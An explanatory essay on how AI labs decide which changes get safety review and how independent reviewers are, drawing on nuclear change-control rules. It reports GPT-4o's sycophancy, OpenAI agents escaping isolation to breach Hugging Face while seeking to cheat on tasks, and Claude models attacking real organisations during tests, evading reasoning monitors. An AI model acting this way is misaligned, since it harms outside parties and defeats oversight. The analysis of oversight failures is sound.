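# Scope and independence of safety review in AI development organisations

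## What do scope and independence mean in a safety review?

A safety review is a check on whether a proposed change to a system could cause serious harm, carried out by someone who can object before the change takes effect. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such changes include training a new model, training an existing one further, rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before anything the user types), giving the model a tool such as a web browser, altering the environments in which it trains, and adjusting the monitors that screen its output. Staff also change the procedures for doing all of this. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but a few are not, and it is often hard to tell which.

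Anyone who sets up a safety review has to decide its scope and its independence. Scope covers how many of the changes the reviewers see and who may declare that a change doesn't affect safety. Independence is how separate the reviewers are from the teams whose work they check. Those teams make up the line organisation, the part of a company that builds or runs the system and is responsible for its output and schedule. The nuclear, chemical and airline industries faced both problems long before AI developers did.

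### One update, from proposal to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please, but most of the process it describes is routine.

Engineers start with a base model, a network that has already learned to predict text, and then post-train it. They first fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training process scores each answer against a set of reward signals, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight on each shape the model's final behaviour.

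Suppose an engineer at OpenAI proposes a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The team tests it alone, and it seems to help. Colleagues are meanwhile testing other changes, perhaps to the model's memory or the freshness of its data. The company merges all these changes into one candidate model. It measures the candidate's maths, coding and conversation with sets of test questions, has in-house experts chat with it to get a feel for its behaviour, and runs safety tests to check whether it meets the company's bar. If the model might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI also tests whether it would help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and has red teamers attack it on purpose. A small number of users then try the candidate in an A/B test, which compares it with the existing model on users' ratings and habits of use. If all the results look good, the company releases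 the update to everyone and monitors it.

A review could sit at the proposal, at the merged candidate or after release, and it would find different things at each.

At the proposal stage, the reviewer looks at a single change. The question is narrow (what sort of answer earns a thumbs-up?), and little is lost by stopping. But the trained model does not exist yet, so the reviewer has to rely mostly on reasoning.

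The merged candidate gives reviewers a real model to test. It is also the first chance to see how the adjustments act together, since adjustments that look beneficial individually can still combine badly. However, the model may by now contain dozens of changes, the launch date is close, and a bad result does not show which change caused it.

The evidence is best after release, because real people are using the model for purposes no tester thought of, but those people also bear the risk. Strictly speaking, a check at this stage comes too late to count as a safety review of the original update, though the company can still use it to decide whether to widen the release or reverse it. Any repair is also a change, and a hurried edit to the system prompt may get less scrutiny than the update it is meant to fix.

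### Scope and the safety label

The scope of a review consists of which changes the reviewers see, when they see them, and which harms they look for. It can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. For example, a lab might examine every new model at length but only just before public release, which leaves out internal deployment, when its own staff and systems are already using the model.

The range of harms a review covers is the easiest part of its scope to overlook, because a review that leaves some out can still look complete from outside. OpenAI says that in spring 2025 the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception served more to track overall progress than to hold up a release. A model could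 therefore pass the whole review without anyone being responsible for blocking it for deceptiveness. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

Choosing which changes to review also raises the difficulty of deciding where the system ends. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have long experience in safety engineering for critical systems such as aircraft flight control. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they warn that complex systems fail when people draw the boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, and leave out the people and services it depends on. They give the example of how a company distributes updates, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a security firm's faulty update disabled computers around the world. A review that covers only changes to the model's weights would miss a change to how updates are distributed.

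Most review schemes sort changes before anyone studies them closely. Each change gets a safety label, which classifies it as safety-relevant or not. If a lab reviews only changes labelled safety-relevant, the label determines whether a change is reviewed.

Calling a change irrelevant to safety is a prediction that it cannot cause serious harm, which is what a review is meant to find out. This prediction is usually made too early, when there is little evidence to support it. The engineer with the thumbs-up signal would fill in the form at the proposal stage, before there is a model to test. The engineer also wants the change to go ahead, and could sincerely file it under product quality and still be wrong.

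Labelling a harmful change as irrelevant to safety is a worse mistake than labelling a harmless one as relevant. A reviewer may lose an afternoon to a harmless change, but everyone can see the lost time. When a team labels a harmful change as irrelevant, the reviewers never learn that there was something to look at, so a lab could mislabel changes for years while its review records showed no problems.

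There is still a fair case for letting the team choose the label, because its members know the change better than anyone and an outsider might do worse after a brief look. Labs and other organisations can move part of the decision outside the team through screening and triggers. Screening is a short first check of many changes to pick out those that need a full review. A trigger is a written condition, such as a new model or a capability threshold, that makes a review compulsory whatever the team thinks. Triggers work well for dangers that the people who wrote them foresaw.

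### Independence and the three lines

Independence is also several things under one name. A reviewer may be free of the reviewed team, or tied to it, in four respects:

- **Reporting line.** Does the reviewer answer to the manager who wants the launch, or to someone else?
- **Budget and career.** Who sets the reviewer's pay, promotion and headcount?
- **Information.** Can the reviewer open the data and question the engineers directly, or only read what the team sends over?
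- **Stop authority.** Can the reviewer halt or refuse a change without the consent of the team that wants it?

In practice, a reviewer can have some of these without the others. A reviewer with a separate boss and a secure job may still depend on test results that the team selected. Another may see everything and conclude that the update is dangerous, but have no power to do more than write a memo.

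The most common scheme for arranging such roles is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, set out in a 2020 position paper. The first line delivers the product and manages its risks. The second line provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first line. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board. A new text replaced the paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm's clients, reports that the core structure is unchanged.

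Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described who would fill these roles at an AI company. At a medium-sized lab, the first line begins with the research lead, whose team in the example above trains the update and who has to manage the risk that it goes wrong. The second line would be a risk management team, along with legal and compliance staff. It might tell the research lead which tests to run on a signal that rewards popularity, and dispute the results. The third line would be an internal auditor, who would not review the update itself but might sample the changes that teams had labelled irrelevant to safety and check how many should have been reviewed. Few labs had such auditors when Schuett wrote, and a follow-up, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), argued for creating the post.

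Schuett suggests that companies should arguably avoid making their technical safety, ethics and policy teams the second line, even though these teams look like the natural choice, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. A lab with many safety researchers may still have nobody whose task is to challenge a launch.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must assign roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Assurance here means checking that a company meets its safety requirements and giving others grounds to believe that it does.

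The IIA asks for internal audit to be accountable to the board, to have unfettered access to people, resources and data, and to be free from interference. The board hires and fires the chief auditor and approves the audit plan and its resources. These arrangements cover three of the four parts of independence well. They deliberately leave out stop authority, because auditors protect their independence by taking no management decisions, and launching a product is surely a management decision. The second line can take part in such decisions, so the IIA regards it as never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines. A safety reviewer who can block an update therefore fits neither role neatly. The power to stop a launch makes the reviewer independent of the team that wants to launch, but also partly answerable for what is released.

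### What wider scope and greater separation cost

Widening the scope of review leaves less time for each change. If a group of reviewers had 400 working hours a month, it could spend 40 hours on each of ten changes, but only one hour on each of 400. An hour may be enough to read a proposal but not to test anything. Screening all 400 changes for fifteen minutes each would take 100 hours, leaving enough time to review 30 of them for ten hours each. But the process would then depend almost entirely on whether the fifteen-minute screening picked out the right changes. A narrower scope allows deeper review but leaves more changes unseen, so whether it is better depends on how often those unseen changes turn out to be harmful.

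Separation also has drawbacks. Schuett collects the main criticisms of the three lines from the literature on banks and other companies. Some critics say that risk staff sit too close to the people who make the profits and pick up their appetite for risk, which is an argument for more distance. Others say that risk staff lack the skill to challenge the first line, or fail to notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. More distance could make both of these problems worse, since engineers who work on a training run every day notice things that never reach a report.

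If a separate department exists to catch mistakes, the people who build the system may also take less care to avoid them, and each side may assume that the other has dealt with a given risk. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". To prevent this, the IIA insists that the first line remains responsible for managing risk, however many others are checking. It also says that independence does not imply isolation, a point that the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) repeats for company boards.

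It is not known whether the three lines model reduces risk. In 2022 Schuett could find no high-quality study of that question, only work on internal audit by itself. One such study surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the study measured only what managers perceived. The model's popularity is also weak evidence, since companies copy one another.

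### Safety cases and criticality

In several hazardous industries, reviewers assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). For the ChatGPT update, the developer might claim in a safety case that the new model is no more likely than the old one to encourage a user's delusions, explain why its tests would reveal such a tendency, and attach the results. A reviewer could then challenge a specific step, for example by arguing that the tests used short conversations and the problem might appear only in long ones.

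Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but dropped much of the practice. AI safety cases are mostly written after development to defend a decision to deploy. In safety engineering, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. If they are right, a safety case also bears on scope, because a case that covers a system's whole life has to account for later changes to it.

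Engineers of critical systems require more independence for some systems than for others. In Bloomfield and Rushby's outline of the engineering process, a step called verification establishes that the finished system meets its safety requirements. How separate the checkers must be from the developers, both technically and organisationally, depends on the system's criticality, roughly how much harm a failure could do. An aircraft's flight controls would need more independent checkers than its cabin lights. Matching the depth of review to the possible harm is called a graded approach.

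They report, however, that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that the failures were in deciding what the safety requirements should be. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the design had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Even fully independent checkers will approve a system if they verify it against an incomplete list of hazards, so independence cannot make up for a gap in scope.

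Bloomfield and Rushby would grade the decision as well as the system, based on how much harm could follow before anyone notices the decision was wrong and whether the company could recover. A developer can roll back an update on its own servers within a day or so, but it cannot recall the same model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

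## Which AI failures came from changes that safety review did not cover?

OpenAI put its April 2025 update to ChatGPT through its whole release process, including safety tests, but nobody had tested for the fault that forced the company to withdraw the update within days. In other cases, staff bypassed an existing review, or the failure began in work that no review covered. Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from accounts the companies wrote afterwards.

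### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The update was one of a series that adjusted GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The update combined several changes, including the thumbs-up signal and an adjustment to the model's memory of past conversations.

Most of the test results were good. The standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, gave no cause for concern, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a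 chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI's in-house testers came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. It is hard to judge how strong the testers' warning was without knowing how often they have the same feeling about updates that turn out well.

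The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and had insisted to one person that they were a divine messenger, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

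OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the damage in combination. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up clicks probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The memory feature also added to the effect in some cases. OpenAI did not publish measurements separating these influences. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the prompt may have contributed too.

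OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Its commitment to block releases over faults such as deception also covers unreliability and personality problems. It applies even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions, and even if the A/B results look good. This changed the safety label on a whole class of problems that the company had handled less formally than its recognised safety risks. OpenAI also said that it would:

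- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, the company undertook to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this happened. In July 2025 the Georgetown paper criticised OpenAI for publishing only summaries of its fixes, without arranging independent verification. It also asked who had authorised the release, since OpenAI's account says only that "we" decided. The paper noted that on 15 April, shortly before the rollout, OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before deployment. That probably made little difference here, because flattering individual users is a different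 problem from manipulating a population, but it did narrow the range of harms under review.

### Grok's prompts and the code around them

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Two of its failures in 2025 came from changes outside the model itself.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this person had bypassed its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

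The July failure began with an update to the code that supplies Grok with its instructions. For about 16 hours on 7 and 8 July, the bot was liable to echo extremist posts, and it published antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI traced this to old instructions that the update had activated, which told the bot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. In its apology on 12 July, the company said that the underlying language model was not at fault and that it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

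xAI did not explain in the apology what review the July update had received, so it is unclear whether someone had labelled the code harmless or nobody had looked at it. A safety review that covered only new models would have missed both changes.

### Disputed approvals at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Two disputes are about releases that allegedly bypassed the board.

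In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then unreleased, without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

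Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, raised the matter again when she testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that she saw the Indian launch as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. However, Microsoft ran the test, so it is debatable how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI.

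The facts about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, are less clear. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reported that Musk's lawyer contended that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert witness on nonprofit organisations testified that, if the lawyer could prove these claims, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His testimony is not evidence that the claims are true.

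Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives a narrower account. Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. If Hagey is right, Altman misstated the legal position, but the model may still have been reviewed before release.

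### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure how well they could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, meaning that they could take actions with software tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for ways to cheat on their tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the activity, so a review tied to public release would not have covered that model.

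OpenAI regarded the tests as routine. To see the models' full abilities, it ran them without the system prompts, classifiers and automatic checks on risky actions that protect its products. It relied on the isolated environment, which it had tested beforehand, to contain the models. Removing the safeguards was apparently an important change. After the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

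OpenAI also used chain-of-thought monitoring during internal work, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning for bad behaviour as it works. Before the incident, these monitors covered many training runs for its most advanced models and most internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on training runs and internal deployments, which it considered the riskiest because they could combine advanced abilities with tools and access to sensitive systems. The ExploitGym runs also gave advanced models tools, along with fewer safeguards and an instruction to break into systems.

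A close review of the work could have found two other warning signs. First, ExploitGym had cautioned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Second, OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common as the run went on, and that training had reinforced them.

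Staff noticed some of the agents' behaviour at the time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team found that they had compromised an internal service. The team closed the weaknesses it knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

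Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, about a week after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings. OpenAI now requires monitoring for this kind of work with its strongest models.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may overstate what wider coverage would have achieved in July, because the company used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to spot this behaviour. Redwood Research, which investigated the models' conduct with METR, another independent research organisation, did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its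 claims.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three happened in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

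In the most damaging incident, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

The cause was a network setting in the test environment, which neither company had checked carefully enough before the runs began. Anthropic concedes that an exercise with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. That label was wrong once the model could reach anything outside the exercise.

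Anthropic spent much of the spring improving its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

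The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident the company had disclosed, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had overlooked. This one dated from January, so it had gone undetected for longer. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

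Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and restarted them with a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment. It also asked its partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, monitor the runs as they happen, and make sure each task can be solved.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't behave as intended. But it later concluded that the models had been biased towards believing that the internet was simulated, and reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them had included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

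Another gap at Anthropic left a large group of users outside an existing safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers designed to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report.

### Five causes, and what wider scope would have fixed

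These failures had five kinds of cause, and some had more than one. The table leaves out Grok's July failure because too little is public about how xAI reviewed the change.

| Cause | Cases | Would wider scope have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | GPT-4o's personality treated as less than a safety matter; fictional exercises assumed to be low-risk; GPT-4 Turbo, if Musk's lawyer is right | Yes, if the reviewers judged the risk better |
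| Right label, missing test | No sycophancy test for GPT-4o; gaps in Anthropic's audits of Claude | Only by covering more kinds of harm |
| Harm from a combination | GPT-4o | Only by testing the merged model for the right harm |
| Review bypassed | Grok in May 2025; the Bing test in India | No |
| Stage outside review | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs; Anthropic's evaluations and contractor chats | Yes, for the most part |

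These cases became known because something went wrong, so they are not a fair sample of changes at AI companies. There is no matching list of unreviewed changes that did no harm, or of dangerous changes that a review stopped, so the cases can help explain how reviews fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Widening the scope of review would have helped most where a whole stage of work was not reviewed. A reviewer who examined the ExploitGym runs in advance could have asked why models with reduced safeguards were not monitored, or what the models would do when a task was impossible. Checking the network connection before Anthropic's tests would probably have prevented those incidents.

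Even so, coverage works only if someone recognises the danger and acts on it. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff let the run continue. Anthropic later tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run. It found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

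If reviewers checked every change, the label could no longer exempt any of them. But reviewers can also misjudge which problems are serious. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. When it froze changes for about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments had stayed in training too long. In a wider review, reviewers would have to assess many more such warnings.

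Reviewing more of the changes to GPT-4o would have done little. OpenAI already tested the merged model, and studying each change more closely might only have confirmed that it looked beneficial alone. The review needed a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI could have added because it had already identified the behaviour as undesirable. Anthropic's gap was harder to close in advance, because someone would first have had to imagine an exercise that looked partly real and could not be solved within the rules.

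Broader rules do not help when people ignore them. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, and Microsoft's test in India went ahead without the joint board's approval. More rules could make this worse by giving more people a reason to avoid waiting for review. A company can make a review harder to bypass by building it into the software, so that nobody can change a live prompt until a second person has approved the edit. That person has to be able to refuse, even when the request comes from a senior executive.

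## How do nuclear plants and other hazardous industries decide which changes to review?

Staff at a nuclear power station are always making changes, such as replacing pumps, rewriting procedures, putting up temporary supports and redoing old calculations with newer software. If a regulator had to approve every change in advance, important proposals would wait in the same queue as trivial ones. Regulators therefore let operators make many changes on their own authority. This means the operator who wants a change also decides whether it needs outside review, just as an AI product team may choose the safety label for its own update.

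The United States has sorted changes this way since 1962 under section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. Britain, the chemical industry and aviation regulators use other methods, and each method can let a dangerous change through in a different way.

### The American rule, step by step

The rule depends on the plant's final safety analysis report. In it, the operator describes the plant's equipment, states what the equipment has to do, and analyses the accidents and other events the plant must withstand, such as floods, fires and losses of power. The operator keeps the report up to date and compares each proposed change with it.

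The plant's engineers decide whether a change is safe and would work before they turn to 10 CFR 50.59. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the American industry trade association's guide to applying the rule, stresses that the rule determines only whether the NRC must approve the change first. People used to confuse the two decisions. Until 1999, the NRC used the term "unreviewed safety question" for any change that needed its approval, which sounded like a finding that the change was unsafe. The agency dropped the term in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that announced a major revision of the rule.

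The operator first checks whether 10 CFR 50.59 applies to the change. A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, always requires a licence amendment. Security plans, emergency plans and quality assurance programmes have their own rules for changes. Maintenance falls under a separate rule, as long as staff return the equipment to its designed condition.

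The exemption for maintenance is an obvious way to avoid evaluation. While the industry was drafting its guidelines, the NRC objected that a plant could not add new electrical loads to a safety bus, which distributes power to safety equipment, and skip the evaluation by calling the work maintenance (Nuclear Energy Institute, *Resolution Status of NRC Nov. 3 Comments on Draft NEI 96-07*). The NRC also noted that leaving a component out of service for maintenance for long enough has the same effect as removing it.

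**Screening.** The operator next decides whether the proposal counts as a "change" in the rule's special sense. According to the current text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, a change is an addition, modification or removal that affects one of three things:

- a design function;
- the method of performing or controlling that function;
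- an evaluation showing that the plant will do what it is supposed to do.

A design function is, roughly, a job that the safety analysis relies on a piece of equipment to do. The Nuclear Energy Institute also includes jobs that support or affect such a function, and the work of ordinary equipment whose failure could start an accident. Replacing an automatic safety action with a manual one would change the method of performing a function, even if the plant kept the same pumps and valves.

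A part can matter to this decision even if the safety report never mentions it. The NRC gives the example of the bearings in a pump. The report may describe only the pump and its required performance, but new bearings could affect that performance, so the operator has to find out whether they would. If the rule covered only the parts named in the report, what the plant reviewed would depend on how detailed an old document was.

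The rule also requires operators to evaluate changes to the methods and performance requirements in the safety report, even if the plant itself does not change. The NRC included these changes because an operator could otherwise loosen a calculation in the report one year and install weaker equipment the next. Each step would look harmless by itself, and the equipment would pass because it satisfied the loosened calculation.

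Tests and experiments get similar treatment if they would take equipment outside the limits or conditions analysed in the report. Including them is sensible because the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test for which its operators had disabled safety systems. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs were also tests with the usual protections removed.

**Evaluation.** If a proposal does not screen out, the operator compares it with eight criteria. The operator must obtain a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

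1. make an accident that the report has analysed more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. more than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed accident;
4. more than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report has not analysed;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report has not analysed;
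7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel's metal cladding or the containment building;
8. depart from a calculation method that the report uses to establish the design or to analyse its safety.

"Consequences" here means the radiation dose. Suppose a plant wants to fit a new type of bearing to an emergency cooling pump. If the new bearing is clearly more likely to seize, the plant needs an amendment because the pump is more likely to malfunction. If the bearing is as reliable as the old one but could fail in a way that also disables a second pump, the plant may need an amendment because the malfunction would have a new result.

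The criterion on calculation methods can require approval for a change that makes the predicted results look safer. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes a containment building with a pressure limit of 50 pounds per square inch, where the existing analysis predicts a peak of 45 in an accident. The plant may adopt an altered method that gives 48 without approval, but it needs approval for one that gives 40. The lower figure increases the calculated margin without making the building any stronger, and the plant could use that margin to justify other changes later.

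If a change meets none of the criteria for a licence amendment, the operator may go ahead without one. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore first learn of a change long after the plant has started using it. The plant keeps records of equipment changes until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures and tests for five years. Changes excluded at the screening stage receive even less attention, because the Nuclear Energy Institute reserves evaluation and reporting for the rest.

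If the change meets any of the criteria, the operator must apply for an amendment and wait for approval before putting the change into effect. Operators had complained that waiting to begin any work would delay projects that take months or years to install. The NRC agreed that an operator may install and test new equipment before the decision if those steps do not themselves need approval. An operator that does so risks having to alter the equipment if the agency refuses to allow its use.

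### The 1999 revision and the complaint behind it

Under the old rule, a plant needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, this covered any increase, however small. Plants and the NRC had long interpreted the rule differently, and the disagreement became pressing in 1996. In March 1998, the agency's commissioners told their staff to draft a version that allowed "minimal" increases without approval.

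The Nuclear Energy Institute made a broader complaint in the foreword to its guidelines. It said that the old rule had controlled changes effectively but had been too restrictive. According to the institute, plants prepared amendment requests for many changes that hardly affected design or operation, and withdrew some beneficial changes when they learned that an amendment would be necessary. The institute represented the companies that paid for this paperwork, and its foreword contains no count or examples of the withdrawn improvements. The complaint is still plausible, because a plant that can keep an old pump without any paperwork may well do so if fitting a slightly better one would take months of correspondence.

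The revision reduced the burden partly by redefining "change". The NRC's first draft counted additions to the plant as changes, and commenters pointed out that even a trivial addition might then need a full evaluation. The final rule therefore defines a change by its effect on design functions, which lets plants screen out minor alterations that could never have met the criteria.

The permission for minimal increases was harder to put into practice. In February 1999, the NRC's executive director for operations told the commissioners that his staff could not distinguish "minimal" from "negligible" when engineers judged a risk without numbers (Travers, 1999, *Plans for Final Rule*). Engineers were supposed to allow increases that were small yet noticeable, but the staff had tried and failed to find a figure that would work for all accidents and malfunctions.

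Under guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000, an increase in radiation dose generally counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 10 units and the limit is 25, a change may add up to 1.5 units. The next change may add up to a tenth of the smaller gap that remains. After ten changes of the maximum size, each counted as minimal, only about 35% of the original gap would be left. Other NRC guidelines can stop the increases earlier, but this example shows why a regulator needs to track the cumulative increase as well as each change.

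The NRC worried that if an operator evaluated several changes together, an improvement in one place could hide a loss of safety in another, and the whole set would go ahead without its approval. Industry commenters replied that some changes only make sense together, such as a new pump and the new procedure for running it. The agency accepted much of this argument and left the details to guidance. Separate evaluations, however, would do little to reveal harm that comes only from a combination of changes, as it probably did with GPT-4o. The rule helps somewhat by requiring each evaluation to take account of revisions to the safety report that resulted from earlier evaluations. The Nuclear Energy Institute also tells plants to look for interactions between changes they are making at the same time.

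### A proposal to measure "minimal"

In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting nuclear plants use numerical risk estimates to decide which changes need review. An operator could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident, to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions.

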